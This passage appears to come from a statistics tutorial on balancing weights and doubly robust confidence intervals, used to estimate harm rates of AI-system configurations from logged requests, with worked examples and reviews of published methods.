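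Uneven weights reduce precision, and the loss is usually summarised by the effective sample size, $(\sum w_i)^2/\sum w_i^2$. This is 3,000 out of 5,000 for configuration 0. For configuration 2, the weights are 2 and 0.33, and the effective sample size is 1,200 out of 2,000. The formula assumes that outcomes are equally noisy for every request, so it overstates the precision for configuration 0, where the large weights fall on sensitive requests and harm is much more variable on those. Configuration 0's standard error is 0.58 points, which is about what 1,350 equally weighted requests would give.

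The two methods give the same result because there are only two kinds of request, and both can assign each kind its own weight. Their results can differ when the covariates have more combinations of values (cells) than the analyst's model can represent.

### Choosing the most even weights that balance

With many covariates, many different sets of weights produce the right averages, and the analyst picks the most even one. Let $f(X)$ again be a list of terms built from the covariates, including the constant 1. For configuration $a$, the problem is to choose weights that

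$$\text{minimise}\ \sum_{i:\,A_i=a} D(w_i) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i:\,A_i=a} w_i\, f(X_i) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n f(X_i),$$

where $D$ is a convex function that penalises uneven weights. The constant term makes the weights sum to $n$, so they are on the same scale as $1/e_a(X)$.

Ben-Michael and colleagues show why matching a few averages can be enough to remove bias. They split the error of a weighted average into three parts: the imbalance in $m_a(X)$, the true expected outcome; the weighted noise in the outcomes; and the chance variation in which requests entered the log. Only the imbalance causes bias. If $m_a(X)=\beta^\top f(X)$ for some coefficients $\beta$, the imbalance is $\beta$ times the gap between the two sides of the constraint. The constraint makes that gap zero, so the bias is zero whatever $\beta$ is, and the analyst doesn't have to estimate $\beta$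 or look at any outcomes. Keeping the weights even limits the noise.

Exact balance is sometimes impossible, and it may need extreme weights when it is possible. A common alternative accepts small gaps and minimises

$$\text{imbalance}^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n^2}\sum_{i:\,A_i=a} w_i^2 .$$

Increasing $\sigma^2$ makes the weights more even but the balance worse. Ben-Michael and colleagues suggest setting it to roughly the variance of the outcome given the covariates, but they say that how to choose it automatically is an open question.

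In *A primer on using balancing weights to estimate inverse probability weights*, Thelen, Miano and Keele (2025) compare the two methods on hospital data. They weighted 5,431 patients on two kinds of blood-pressure drug to balance 33 covariates. Weights from a logistic regression removed 81% of the average imbalance, and balancing weights removed 99.99%. The effective sample size was also slightly higher with balancing weights (5,020 against 4,992), so in this case better balance did not reduce precision. But they fitted the logistic regression only once. In practice, an analyst who saw poor balance would add terms and refit, so the comparison partly measures how much of that work balancing weights save.

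### Entropy balancing and stable balancing weights

The best-known versions differ mainly in $D$ and in how strictly they enforce balance.

Entropy balancing (Hainmueller, 2012) uses $D(w)=w(\log w-1)$, normally requires exact balance, and always gives positive weights. The analyst chooses how many moments to match, as *A tutorial comparing different covariate balancing methods* (2020) explains. Matching one moment equalises the covariates' means, and matching two also equalises their variances. Hainmueller's method reweights a control group to resemble a treated group. To estimate target means, the analyst instead reweights each configuration's requests to resemble the whole log.

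Stable balancing weights (Zubizarreta, 2015) have the smallest variance possible while being non-negative, averaging one, and balancing each covariate's average approximately, within a tolerance the analyst sets. Because the weights are non-negative, the estimate can't fall outside the range of the observed outcomes, so an estimated harm rate can't be negative. Without that restriction, squared-error weights can be negative, and the estimate then extrapolates beyond the requests the configuration handled.

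In 2018, Li and Li noted that methods of this kind usually dealt with two treatments. Extending them to more configurations mostly means solving the same problem once for each, since the problem for configuration $a$ involves only that configuration's requests and the averages of the whole log.

### The propensity model inside the weights

Balancing weights seem to avoid modelling the assignment, but a propensity model is implicit in them. At the solution of the optimisation problem there is a vector of multipliers $\lambda$, one for each balanced term, such that

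$$D'(w_i)=\lambda^\top f(X_i).$$

Every weight is therefore a fixed function of a linear combination of the terms, just as in a regression model. The choice of $D$ determines the function, and since $w_i$ stands in for $1/e_a(X_i)$, it also determines the form of the propensity score:

| Dispersion penalty $D(w)$ | Weight | Implied propensity score |
|---|---|---|
| $w^2/2$ | $\lambda^\top f(X)$ | one over a linear function |
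| $w(\log w-1)$ | $\exp\{\lambda^\top f(X)\}$ | log-linear |
| $(w-1)\{\log(w-1)-1\}$ | $1+\exp\{\lambda^\top f(X)\}$ | logistic |

Finding the weights and finding $\lambda$ are dual problems, meaning two forms of the same problem. *Learning density ratios in causal inference using Bregman-Riesz regression* (2025) proves more generally that balancing weights and a broad family of regressions for the inverse propensity score are dual problems, and that their optimal values are equal when both have solutions.

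Even with a logistic form, the fit differs from ordinary logistic regression. To predict whether a request goes to configuration $a$, maximum likelihood picks the coefficients that solve

$$\sum_{i=1}^n \left\{1\{A_i=a\}-\hat e_a(X_i)\right\} f(X_i)=0,$$

while balancing solves

$$\sum_{i=1}^n \left\{\frac{1\{A_i=a\}}{\hat e_a(X_i)}-1\right\} f(X_i)=0.$$

The balancing equations are the likelihood equations with each request's term divided by its propensity score. This division penalises errors most where the score is small, which is also where errors most distort a weighted average. Ben-Michael, Feller and Keele (2026), in *A Weighting Framework for Clusters as Confounders in Observational Studies*, describe balancing weights as a propensity model fitted with a slightly different loss function. Fitting an assignment model this way is also called calibrated estimation, and some doubly robust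 confidence intervals depend on it.

Balancing weights still give a consistent estimate when $m_a(X)$ isn't linear in the balanced terms, provided the implied propensity model is correct, because the weights then converge to the true inverse propensity weights. Zhao and Percival (2015), in *Entropy balancing is doubly robust*, proved this for entropy balancing with a linear outcome model and a logistic propensity model, although Hainmueller's proposal modelled neither. The logistic model applies to effects on a treated group, for which the correct weights are the odds $e/(1-e)$. For target means over the whole log, entropy weights imply the log-linear model in the table, which can give propensity scores above one.

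### One model for all configurations, or separate weights for each?

The covariate balancing propensity score (Imai and Ratkovic, 2014) combines the two approaches. It keeps the logistic model but chooses its coefficients using balance conditions as well as the likelihood equations. There are then more equations than coefficients, so the fit trades them off against each other and balance is usually only approximate. Imai and Ratkovic also extended the method to treatments with more than two values.

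Exact balance is hard to achieve with one joint model because the model has fewer free coefficients than there are balance equations. With three configurations and $p$ terms, a multinomial logistic model has $2p$ free coefficients, but balancing each configuration against the whole log takes $3p$ equations. Solving a separate weighting problem for each configuration gives $3p$ multipliers, one for each equation.

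In *Globally Efficient Nonparametric Inference of Average Treatment Effects*, Chan, Yam and Zhang weight each group separately. Their empirical calibration weights exactly balance each group against the full data while staying as close as possible to one, under any of a wide class of distance measures. Entropy weights, squared-error weights and the logistic form in the table are all special cases. When there are two groups, they also match each other, and Chan and colleagues call this three-way balance. When there are several, each is calibrated to the full data in the same way.

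The drawback is that the weights generally don't fit any single propensity model. The scores implied by separately calibrated weights need not sum to one across configurations for every kind of request, as true propensity scores do. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that their estimator isn't fully efficient when it balances a fixed list of terms. They prove that it attains the same precision bound as AIPW with two correct models if the list grows with the sample.

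The proof relies on strong conditions. The propensity score must have more than 13 continuous derivatives for each covariate, so more than 130 with ten covariates, and the number of terms must grow more slowly than $n^{1/11}$. At that rate, making the log a thousand times larger would less than double the number of terms. Chan and colleagues reply that there is usually no reason to think these functions aren't smooth. The theorem shows that balance alone can be enough in principle, but it is little help in choosing terms for a particular log.

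### What is balanced matters more than how

Suppose the log records two facts about each request: whether the account is new and whether the conversation is long. Each of the four combinations makes up 25% of all requests, but one configuration received them in different proportions:

| Account and conversation | All requests | This configuration's requests | Harm rate, case A | Harm rate, case B |
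|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old, short | 25% | 40% | 1% | 1% |
| Old, long | 25% | 10% | 1% | 3% |
| New, short | 25% | 10% | 1% | 3% |
| New, long | 25% | 40% | 9% | 5% |

Half of this configuration's requests come from new accounts, and half also belong to long conversations, the same shares as in the whole log. Because these two averages already match, the most even weights that balance them are equal weights, and the weighted estimate is the raw average.

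In case A, where harm is high only when both risk factors are present, that estimate is 4.2%, but the true target mean is 3%. In case B, harm is additive, with each risk factor adding two points, and the estimate is exactly 3%.

Ben-Michael and colleagues give a formula that accounts for the 1.2-point error. It splits the harm rates in case A into their best additive approximation (−1%, 3%, 3% and 7%) and a remainder (+2, −2, −2 and +2 points). The weights balance the additive part, but the remainder averages +1.2 points over this configuration's requests and zero over all requests.

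A propensity model with the same two terms fails in the same way. If the configuration handled half of all traffic, its true propensity scores in the four cells are 80%, 20%, 20% and 80%. These average 50% for new accounts, old accounts, long conversations and short ones, so a logistic regression without a product term gives every request a score of 50%. Adding the product of the two covariates fixes both methods. The weights become 0.625 in the over-represented cells and 2.5 in the others, and both estimates are 3%. The effective sample size falls to 3,200 for every 5,000 requests.

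The two routes give different answers if the configuration instead handled 10% of the requests in each of the first three cells and 70% in the last. New accounts then make up 80% of its log, as do long conversations, and weights based on only those two covariates give:

| Weights | New accounts after weighting | Estimate, case A | Estimate, case B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 6.6% | 4.2% |
| Logistic regression by maximum likelihood | 28% | 2.5% | 2.1% |
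| Entropy balancing | 50% | 3.9% | 3.0% |
| Squared-error balancing | 50% | 3.5% | 3.0% |
| Truth | 50% | 3.0% | 3.0% |

The logistic regression assigns a score of 2.6% to short conversations on old accounts, where the true score is 10%, so those requests get nearly four times their proper weight. Balancing prevents that error in the averages it controls, so it is exact in case B. It isn't guaranteed to be exact in case A, where the logistic weights happen to be as accurate as the squared-error weights and more accurate than the entropy weights.

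### Which terms to balance

If all the covariates are categorical, balancing every interaction removes the bias whatever the harm rates are. But 20 two-valued covariates have more than a million combinations, and most would be empty in any one configuration's log. Trying to balance them all would leave imbalances everywhere, though balancing too few interactions would leave bias. As a compromise, Ben-Michael and colleagues favour balancing single covariates closely and allowing larger imbalances in higher-order interactions, assuming that these usually affect the outcome less.

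Kernel balancing replaces the hand-picked list of terms with a measure of similarity between pairs of requests. Every measure corresponds to a list of terms, often infinite, and the analyst balances a short summary of that list. But the usual measures depend only on the covariates, so the weights may balance differences unrelated to harm.

*Forest Kernel Balancing Weights* (Shen, Ben-Michael and colleagues, 2026) learns the similarity measure from the outcomes. The analyst trains a random forest or a related tree model to predict the outcome, then counts how often two observations end up in the same final branch of a tree. Observations that often share a branch are similar in ways that matter for the outcome. The counts form a similarity matrix, and the analyst balances its main components, often along with the raw covariates. In case A, trees that predicted harm well would separate long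 conversations on new accounts from everything else, so the weights would balance that cell.

In the paper's simulations, this reduced both bias and overall error compared with standard kernels. The same features also improved the covariate balancing propensity score, which suggests that the gain comes from the choice of features rather than from a particular weighting method. The paper covers only two groups and estimates the effect on the treated one. An analyst can settle ordinary balancing weights before looking at any outcomes, and this method lacks that advantage.

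### Adding an outcome model may add less than it seems

An analyst can use balancing weights in AIPW in place of $1/\hat e_a(X)$. The outcome model then corrects for whatever imbalance the weights leave. *Augmented balancing weights as linear regression* (Bruns-Smith, Dukes and colleagues, 2024) proves that when the weights and the outcome model are both linear in the same terms, the combined estimator is numerically identical to a single linear regression, so the two parts are not separate safeguards in that case.

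In the running example, sensitive requests make up 4% of configuration 0's log and 20% of all logged requests, a gap of 16 points. Suppose cautious weights close three quarters of that gap, raising the weighted share to 16%. Suppose also that the outcome model is a penalised regression, which shrinks its coefficients towards zero to limit noise, and that it estimates the extra harm of a sensitive request at 10 points when ordinary least squares (OLS) would correctly estimate 19.

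The weighted average is 0.84 × 1% + 0.16 × 20% = 4.04%. The outcome model adds 10 points of harm for the missing 4% of requests, which is 0.40 points, and the total is 4.44%. A single regression with a coefficient of 16.75 points gives the same answer: 1.76% + 0.16 × 16.75 = 4.44%. That coefficient is three quarters of the OLS value plus one quarter of the penalised value. In general, for term $j$,

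$$\hat\beta_j = (1-a_j)\,\hat\beta_j^{\text{penalised}} + a_j\,\hat\beta_j^{\text{OLS}},$$

where $a_j$ is the share of the gap in that term that the weights close. If they close every gap, all the $a_j$ equal one and the estimate is the OLS estimate of 4.8%, however carefully the analyst built the penalised model. The estimator also reduces to OLS if the outcome model was OLS to begin with.

This can happen without the analyst noticing. When Bruns-Smith and colleagues re-analysed LaLonde's 1986 data on a job-training programme, cross-validation set the penalty on the weights to exactly zero, so their estimator gave the same answer as OLS. They warn against tuning the weights by cross-validation alone, because it can choose zero even when OLS is far from the best option.

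The theorem is compatible with double robustness, because OLS already has a form of it. Han and Ding (2026) show in *Imputation is all you need* that an estimator using only an outcome model, in their case a separate least-squares regression for each treatment group, is also a weighted average of the group's observed outcomes. The weights exactly balance every term in the regression, and in large samples they are the best approximation to $1/e_a(X)$ that those terms allow. The bias is then a product of two errors, one in approximating the outcome and one in approximating the inverse propensity score, as it is for AIPW. For configuration 0, the regression on the kind of request uses weights of 0.83 and 5 without a fitted propensity model.

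So the regression can be right in two ways, but both depend on the same list of terms. In case A with the 40/10/10/40 log, an analyst who leaves out the product term gets 4.2% from the weights, from the outcome regression and from the two combined. Agreement between the three is therefore no evidence that any of them is correct. A second model helps only if it can be right where the first is wrong, for instance because it includes other interactions.

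The exact equivalence covers a wide range of methods, including kernel regression and some random forests, but not general neural networks or outcome models with a logistic link. With non-negative squared-error weights, the relevant OLS regression uses only the requests with positive weight. Entropy weights aren't linear in the terms, so the formula holds for them only approximately. But if they balance the terms exactly, adding any linear outcome model in those terms leaves the estimate unchanged, because no imbalance remains for it to correct.

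### Measuring balance across several configurations

With two groups, analysts usually check balance with the standardised difference, which is the difference between the groups' covariate averages divided by the standard deviation. They commonly treat values below 0.1 as negligible. With three configurations there are three pairwise differences for each covariate, and with six there are fifteen. There is no agreed way to combine them, but most analysts report the mean or the maximum.

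Linden (2026), in *Cohen's f or Mean Standardized Differences?*, compares these with Cohen's $f$, a measure from the analysis of variance:

$$f=\sqrt{\sum_{a}\frac{n_a}{n}\,d_a^2}.$$

Here $n_a$ is the number of requests that configuration $a$ handled, and $d_a$ is the standardised difference between its covariate average and the overall average. In the running example before weighting, the share of sensitive requests has an $f$ of 0.62, a mean pairwise difference of 1.10 and a maximum pairwise difference of 1.65. The measures are on different scales, so the 0.1 convention doesn't apply to $f$, and Linden gives no validated threshold to use instead.

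Linden simulated 96,000 datasets with three, four or six groups and checked how well each measure tracked the actual bias of the final estimate. Across weighted and unweighted data together, the correlation was about 0.93 for both $f$ and the mean difference, and it was about as high in the unweighted data alone. With weights from a correct propensity model, which is closer to what an analyst checking finished weights faces, it fell to 0.79 for both. The maximum did slightly worse throughout. When Linden added a squared term and an interaction to the outcome, the correlation after weighting fell to about 0.69 for $f$. The only wrong propensity model he tried left out one interaction and barely increased the bias, so the study provides little evidence of how well these measures detect a seriously wrong model.

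The main drawback of $f$ for comparing configurations is that it gives little weight to small groups. If a configuration with 5% of the traffic differs by half a standard deviation from two others, which match each other, $f$ is only 0.11, while the mean pairwise difference is 0.33 and the maximum is 0.5. Linden therefore recommends reporting the separate differences alongside $f$. This matters most when the configuration of interest is a new safeguard on a small share of traffic.

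These measures don't show whether unchecked terms are balanced. In the 40/10/10/40 log, all three are zero for both covariates, although the estimate in case A is 1.2 points too high. Exact balancing weights make the measures zero for every balanced term by construction, so they are informative only for terms left out of the optimisation, such as the product of the two covariates.

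## When do confidence intervals survive a wrong assignment model?

The AIPW estimate is doubly robust, meaning that it is consistent if either the assignment model or the outcome model is right. Its usual confidence interval is not guaranteed to keep its stated coverage under that condition, so an analyst can get an accurate estimate with a margin of error that is far too small. An interval that does keep its coverage is harder to construct.

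An assignment model can be wrong because it uses the right covariates incorrectly or because the log lacks a relevant covariate. *A review and evaluation of doubly robust approaches* (Zhang, Lüdtke and Robitzsch, 2026) lists two corresponding assumptions, that the data include all relevant covariates and that the analyst's model adjusts for them correctly. This section assumes that the log is complete and only the modelling is wrong, for instance because the analyst left out a product term. If a covariate is missing from the log, the outcome model can't use it either, so double robustness doesn't help. Most of the theory is for two arms, so the examples compare one configuration with all the others combined.

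### A correct estimate with the wrong margin of error

For configuration 0 of the running example, with a log of 10,000 requests, the usual confidence interval comes from the variance of the AIPW scores (the influence-function formula). As before, the wrong models ignore the kind of request, so for every request the wrong assignment model gives a propensity score of 50% and the wrong outcome model predicts 1.76% harm.

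| Assignment model | Outcome model | Estimate | Usual margin | Correct margin | Coverage of the usual 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 4.8% | ±1.1 | ±1.1 | 95% |
| Constant (wrong) | Right | 4.8% | ±0.4 | ±1.1 | 49% |
| Right | Constant (wrong) | 4.8% | ±1.2 | ±1.1 | 97% |

In the second row the estimate is fine, but half of the intervals miss the true value because the formula leaves out the uncertainty in the fitted harm rates. With a constant score of 50%, each sensitive request that configuration 0 handled has a weight of 2 in the formula. But its outcome also changes the fitted harm rate for sensitive requests, which the estimate applies to the 90% of them that configuration 0 never handled. This adds 8 to the outcome's weight in the estimate, for a total of 10, which is one over the true propensity score. If the analyst had known the harm rates in advance,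 ±0.4 would have been correct.

Ghosh and Tan (2020), in *Doubly Robust Semiparametric Inference Using Regularized Calibrated Estimation with High-dimensional Data*, give the general expansion. Write $\alpha$ for the outcome model's coefficients and $\gamma$ for the assignment model's, with a bar for the values that the fits approach as the log grows. If at least one model is right, then in large samples

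$$\hat\mu(a)-\mu(a)\approx\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\{\bar\varphi_i-\mu(a)\}+D_\alpha^\top(\hat\alpha-\bar\alpha)+D_\gamma^\top(\hat\gamma-\bar\gamma),$$

where $\bar\varphi_i$ is the AIPW score computed with the limiting models. The usual formula covers only the first term. The other two measure how errors in the fitted coefficients pass into the estimate, and for AIPW their multipliers are

$$D_\alpha=E\left[\left(1-\frac{1\{A=a\}}{\bar e_a(X)}\right)\frac{\partial \bar m_a(X)}{\partial\alpha}\right],\qquad D_\gamma=-E\left[\frac{1\{A=a\}\{Y-\bar m_a(X)\}}{\bar e_a(X)^2}\,\frac{\partial \bar e_a(X)}{\partial\gamma}\right].$$

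$D_\alpha$ is zero if the assignment model is right, and $D_\gamma$ is zero if the outcome model is right. The usual formula is correct when both models are right. When the assignment model is wrong, the error in fitting the *outcome* model no longer drops out.

Wu, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is the Double-Robust Estimator for Causal Inference Not Doubly Robust*, also trace the failure to uncertainty in the fitted models. But their derivation treats the outcome model as known and concentrates on fitting the assignment model. The usual formula would be correct in that case by Ghosh and Tan's expansion, so Ghosh and Tan better explain where the problem comes from.

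With ordinary parametric models, such as a logistic regression with a fixed list of terms, there are two standard remedies. The sandwich formula stacks the equations that fit the assignment and outcome models with the AIPW equation. If $A$ is the average derivative of the stacked equations and $B$ is their average outer product, the variance matrix of all the estimates is $A^{-1}B(A^{-1})^\top/n$, which includes the uncertainty from both fits. The bootstrap repeatedly draws a new log of the same size from the old one with replacement, refits both models and recomputes the estimate, then measures how much the estimate varies over thousands of draws. *Double Robust Variance Estimation with Parametric Working Models* (Shook-Sa, Zivich and colleagues, 2024) shows that both remedies give valid intervals in large samples if either model is right.

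An analysis of 782 births in a Zambian trial among women with HIV used all three methods to estimate the effect of anaemia on birth weight. The estimate stayed near −40 grams when either the outcome model or the assignment model was deliberately simplified. Simplifying the outcome model made the usual standard errors larger than the sandwich ones, as in the third row of the table. In theory, a wrong assignment model can make the usual interval either too narrow or too wide.

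Few analysts seem to take this precaution. Shook-Sa and colleagues cite a 2023 review of papers that used targeted minimum loss-based estimation, the AIPW-related method described earlier. Only a third of those papers reported how they computed variances. Of these, 72% used the influence-function formula, 21% used the bootstrap, and none mentioned the sandwich estimator.

### Why machine learning doesn't settle the matter

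The sandwich formula needs a fixed, finite list of coefficients, so it can't be used with many of the flexible machine-learning methods an analyst might choose to avoid a wrong assignment model. The errors of these methods also shrink more slowly than $n^{-1/2}$, so they can bias the estimate by more than its sampling noise.

Confidence intervals from cross-fitted AIPW remain valid if the product of the outcome model's and assignment model's errors shrinks faster than $n^{-1/2}$. *Three Routes to One Answer* (2026) gives the same condition for targeted minimum loss-based estimation and double machine learning, the general name for such cross-fitted estimators. A very accurate outcome model can make up for a mediocre assignment model, but only if the assignment model's error eventually goes to zero. If that error levels off above zero, the product shrinks only as fast as the outcome model's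 error, which is too slow for a flexible model.

Suppose the assignment model for configuration 0 stays at a constant 50%. With 10,000 requests, a flexible outcome model underestimates harm on sensitive requests by 2 points, and this error shrinks like $n^{-1/3}$. The correction removes only a fifth of the error, so 0.2 × 0.8 × 2 = 0.32 points of bias remain. If the standard error is 0.58 points and the analyst knows it exactly, the bias is about half a standard error and a 95% interval covers the truth 91% of the time. As the number of requests grows, the estimate converges to the truth but coverage gets worse, because the bias shrinks more slowly than the standard error. With ten million requests, the bias is 0.032 points, the standard error is 0.018 points and coverage is 59%.

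*Perturbed Double Machine Learning* (2025) also argues that, for learners that converge slowly in general, the standard interval is justified only when the bias from the fitted models is negligible relative to the noise. *Doubly robust pointwise confidence intervals for a monotonic continuous treatment effect curve* (2025) warns that even flexible learners need the true relationship to have some structure, such as few relevant covariates or only low-order interactions. Without it, they can converge so slowly that they are effectively misspecified. This could easily happen with a log that contains free text and months of account history.

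### Fitting the models so that their errors drop out

Ghosh and Tan's expansion suggests fitting the two models in a way that makes the multipliers $D_\alpha$ and $D_\gamma$ zero even when one model is wrong. Statisticians first did this with few covariates, partly to avoid the sandwich calculation. *Model-assisted inference for treatment effects using regularized calibrated estimation with high-dimensional data* (Tan, 2018; journal version 2020) extended the method to cases where covariate terms may outnumber observations.

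Tan's method uses a logistic assignment model and an outcome model with the same terms $f(X)$. It fits the assignment model using the balance equations of the previous section instead of maximum likelihood. A lasso penalty sets many coefficients to exactly zero and allows each term to be out of balance by up to a small tolerance. The method then fits the outcome model, also with a lasso penalty, on the requests that configuration $a$ handled, weighting each by $(1-\hat e_a)/\hat e_a$. Finally, it applies ordinary AIPW with the usual variance formula.

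With a linear outcome model, errors in its coefficients change the estimate by

$$(\hat\alpha-\bar\alpha)^\top\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\left\{1-\frac{1\{A_i=a\}}{\hat e_a(X_i)}\right\}f(X_i).$$

The second factor is the imbalance left in the terms, which the balance equations keep small whether or not the assignment model is right. The weighted outcome fit likewise keeps small the factor that multiplies errors in $\hat\gamma$. The effect of each error is therefore the product of two small quantities. With $p$ terms, both are of order $\sqrt{\log p/n}$, leaving aside constants and the number of nonzero coefficients. For 800 observations and 200 terms, that is 0.081, which is larger than the sampling noise of order $1/\sqrt{800}=0.035$, but the product is only 0.007. Under maximum likelihood, the second factor need not be small when a model is wrong, so the effect can be of the same order as the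 error itself.

The four-cell example from the previous section shows the gain from balance equations when long conversations on new accounts make up 70% of the configuration's requests. In case B harm is additive, so a linear outcome model without a product term is right, but a logistic assignment model without one is wrong. With a log of 10,000 requests, 2,500 of them handled by this configuration, fitting the assignment model by maximum likelihood and the outcome model by least squares gives an estimate of 3.0%. The usual formula gives a margin of ±1.3 percentage points, but the correct margin is ±0.9, so this time the wrong assignment model makes the interval too wide. Fitting the assignment model with balance equations instead gives a margin of ±0.7, which is correct.

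This protection requires the total number of nonzero coefficients in the two models, times $\log p$, to be small compared with $\sqrt n$. With $n = 800$ observations and $p = 200$ terms, five nonzero coefficients already make the two quantities about equal. A log with a million requests allows far more nonzero coefficients.

The outcome model also has to be linear. Harm is a yes-or-no outcome, for which most analysts would choose a logistic model. An error in a logistic model's coefficients affects each request in proportion to $\bar m_a(1-\bar m_a)$, so a request with a 20% chance of harm gets about 16 times the weight of one with a 1% chance. The terms would have to balance under these extra weights, which the balance equations don't ensure. A correct assignment model does ensure it, because it balances every function of the covariates. Tan's interval with a logistic outcome model is therefore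 valid when the assignment model is right, even if the outcome model is wrong, but it isn't guaranteed to be valid when only the outcome model is right. Tan sketches a version that relies on the outcome model instead, but the analyst would have to know which model to trust.

Ghosh and Tan remove that choice by balancing the terms with the extra weights. This couples the two fits, because the balance equations now depend on the outcome coefficients and the outcome equations depend on the propensity scores. Together, the equations may have no solution or several. Their algorithm instead fits both models conventionally, uses the preliminary outcome model to refit the assignment model, and then uses the new propensity scores to refit the outcome model. The resulting interval is valid if either model is correct, under similar limits on the number of nonzero coefficients. Their numerical studies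 cover other regression problems, not average treatment effects, so the support for using the method to compare configurations is theoretical.

Tan did simulate average outcomes. These are the coverage rates of nominal 95% intervals for one arm's mean, with a linear outcome model, 800 observations and 200 covariates, in two versions of the simulation:

| Which model is right | Maximum likelihood and least squares, with lasso | Tan's calibrated fits |
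|---|---|---|
| Both | 85.9% and 85.8% | 89.1% and 88.5% |
| Assignment only | 91.0% and 86.6% | 91.5% and 91.8% |
| Outcome only | 92.5% and 92.6% | 91.2% and 90.1% |

The last row is the relevant one for a wrong assignment model, and there the calibrated intervals did slightly worse than the conventional ones. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which concerns large samples, and the wrong assignment model in this design is close enough to the truth to pass standard checks. But this result gives little evidence that the method helps in practice when the assignment model is wrong. None of the intervals reached 95% coverage, even when both models were right.

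Another option is to fit several candidate assignment models. The confidence interval in *Multiply Robust Inference of Average Treatment Effects by High-dimensional Empirical Likelihood* (Xia and Qiu, 2025) is valid if any one of the candidates, or some weighted combination of them, is right, or if the outcome model is right. The motivating data came from five medical centres and two studies, but the released file doesn't record which centre or study each patient came from. Logs that pool several rollout rules without recording which rule applied would raise the same difficulty.

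### Calibrating predictions after the fact

Tan's approach prescribes how to fit the models, but a 2014 paper by Mark van der Laan began a line of work that corrects the output of any machine-learning method. David Benkeser and colleagues developed it further in 2017. The harmful part of the product of errors depends on how one model's errors vary with the other model's predictions, which can be estimated by a regression on one or two variables, however many covariates the log contains. These estimators run such regressions and update both models repeatedly until they have removed the harmful part. The interval is then valid if one model's error shrinks faster than $n^{-1/4}$, even if the other model converges to the wrong function.

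Lars van der Laan, Luedtke and Carone (2024), in *Doubly robust inference via calibration*, point out that this updating is slow on large datasets and that each new kind of target needs its own algorithm. Their alternative, calibrated debiased machine learning, uses "calibration" in the forecasting sense, meaning that 5% of the requests with a predicted harm rate of 5% should turn out harmful. For one configuration's target mean, it works as follows.

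1. **Cross-fitting.** Fit the assignment and outcome models with any method, and compute cross-fitted predictions and propensity scores.
2. **Isotonic regression.** Sort the requests that configuration $a$ handled by predicted harm, and replace the predictions with the step function that fits the actual outcomes best without ever decreasing. Each step's value is the average outcome of the requests on it. Do the same for the propensity scores, using every request and whether configuration $a$ handled it.
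3. **AIPW.** Put the recalibrated predictions and scores into the usual formula.
4. **Bootstrap.** Resample the requests and repeat steps 2 and 3, leaving the original machine-learning models alone. The spread of the results gives the standard error.

The last step is cheap because the slow part, training the models, happens only once.

In the running example, suppose an outcome model predicts 1% harm for ordinary requests and 18% for sensitive ones, when the true rate for sensitive requests is 20%. With a constant assignment model, AIPW would be biased. Isotonic regression moves the 18% to the average observed among sensitive requests, about 20%, and removes the bias. More generally, it can undo any distortion that keeps the predictions in the right order. It can't correct an outcome model that gives every request the same prediction, because the fit then has only one step, which equals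 the raw average.

After step 2, the outcome errors on each step sum to zero. Any part of the assignment model's error that depends only on predicted harm therefore multiplies outcome errors that cancel, so it adds noise rather than bias. The interval is valid only if the remaining error is small, which requires two main conditions.

The rate condition requires the error of one of the two recalibrated models to shrink faster than $n^{-1/4}$. The other model may converge arbitrarily slowly, or to the wrong function. This condition is weaker than the one for ordinary AIPW. Suppose there are ten covariates and the propensity score has smoothness 2, where smoothness is roughly the number of derivatives a function has. Ordinary AIPW then needs an outcome function with smoothness above 12.5, while the calibrated version needs smoothness above 5, however rough the propensity score is.

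The second condition is partial orthogonality. For an accurate outcome model and a poor assignment model, let $\Delta=1/\hat e_a-1/e_a$ be the error in the weights. Averaging over the requests that configuration $a$ handled, the condition is that

$$E\big[\{E(\Delta\mid\hat m_a,m_a)-E(\Delta\mid\hat m_a)\}\{m_a-E(m_a\mid\hat m_a)\}\big]$$

is at most of the order of the outcome model's mean squared error. Once predicted harm is known, in other words, true harm should tell us little more about where the weights are wrong. It is enough that the average weight error changes smoothly with predicted and true harm. The condition can fail when the remaining errors of the two models line up, which might happen if both learners struggle with the same interaction. No analyst can check it directly, since it involves the true harm rates. Van der Laan and colleagues cite proofs that some such assumption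 is unavoidable, because nothing improves on ordinary doubly robust estimators without one.

The interval is also weaker if one of the two models converges to the wrong function. It is then valid for any fixed data-generating process as the log grows, but the log size at which it becomes reliable can differ greatly between processes that are almost indistinguishable. So it is still worth trying to get both models right.

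Van der Laan and colleagues tested the method on benchmark datasets that combine real covariates with simulated outcomes, so the true effect is known. Both methods used the same type of boosted-tree models. Bias is relative to the average size of the effect, and the intervals are nominally 95%.

| Benchmark | Bias, AIPW | Bias, calibrated | Coverage, AIPW | Coverage, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
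| ACIC 2017, setting 18 | 0.371 | 0.169 | 21% | 71% |
| ACIC 2017, setting 20 | 1.82 | 0.534 | 29% | 89% |
| ACIC 2017, setting 22 | 0.040 | 0.022 | 40% | 80% |
| ACIC 2017, setting 24 | 0.316 | 0.087 | 30% | 90% |
| ACIC 2018, 10,000 records | 1.47 | 1.50 | 63% | 73% |
| IHDP | 0.129 | 0.132 | 58% | 55% |
| Lalonde CPS | 0.105 | 0.070 | 14% | 65% |
| Lalonde PSID | 0.042 | 0.024 | 48% | 83% |
| Twins | 0.060 | 0.057 | 96% | 96% |

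These are large improvements over AIPW where AIPW does badly. But the calibrated intervals reached 95% coverage only on the Twins data, where the AIPW intervals also reached it. On the two Lalonde sets, the calibrated estimates had less bias but a larger root mean squared error, which rose from 0.19 to 0.33 on one and to 0.43 on the other. An analyst who wants a single best guess might still prefer AIPW on the Lalonde sets.

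A separate simulation generated 5,000 datasets at each sample size from 250 to 10,000, with one of the two models deliberately wrong. Both the calibrated method and Benkeser's had less bias and better coverage than AIPW. When the calibrated estimate was paired with the usual variance formula, the intervals covered too often or too rarely, depending on which model was wrong. The bootstrap step is therefore necessary unless both models are consistent. None of these tests used logs from an AI system.

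### When both models are wrong

All these guarantees require at least one good model. If both models in the running example ignore the kind of request, AIPW gives 1.76 ± 0.36% with 10,000 requests, but the true value is 4.8%. The sandwich formula and the bootstrap give the same margin because they correctly measure how much the estimate would vary from log to log, but it would vary around 1.76% rather than 4.8%. Tan says that the calibrated interval then covers the value the estimator converges to, which generally differs from the true mean.

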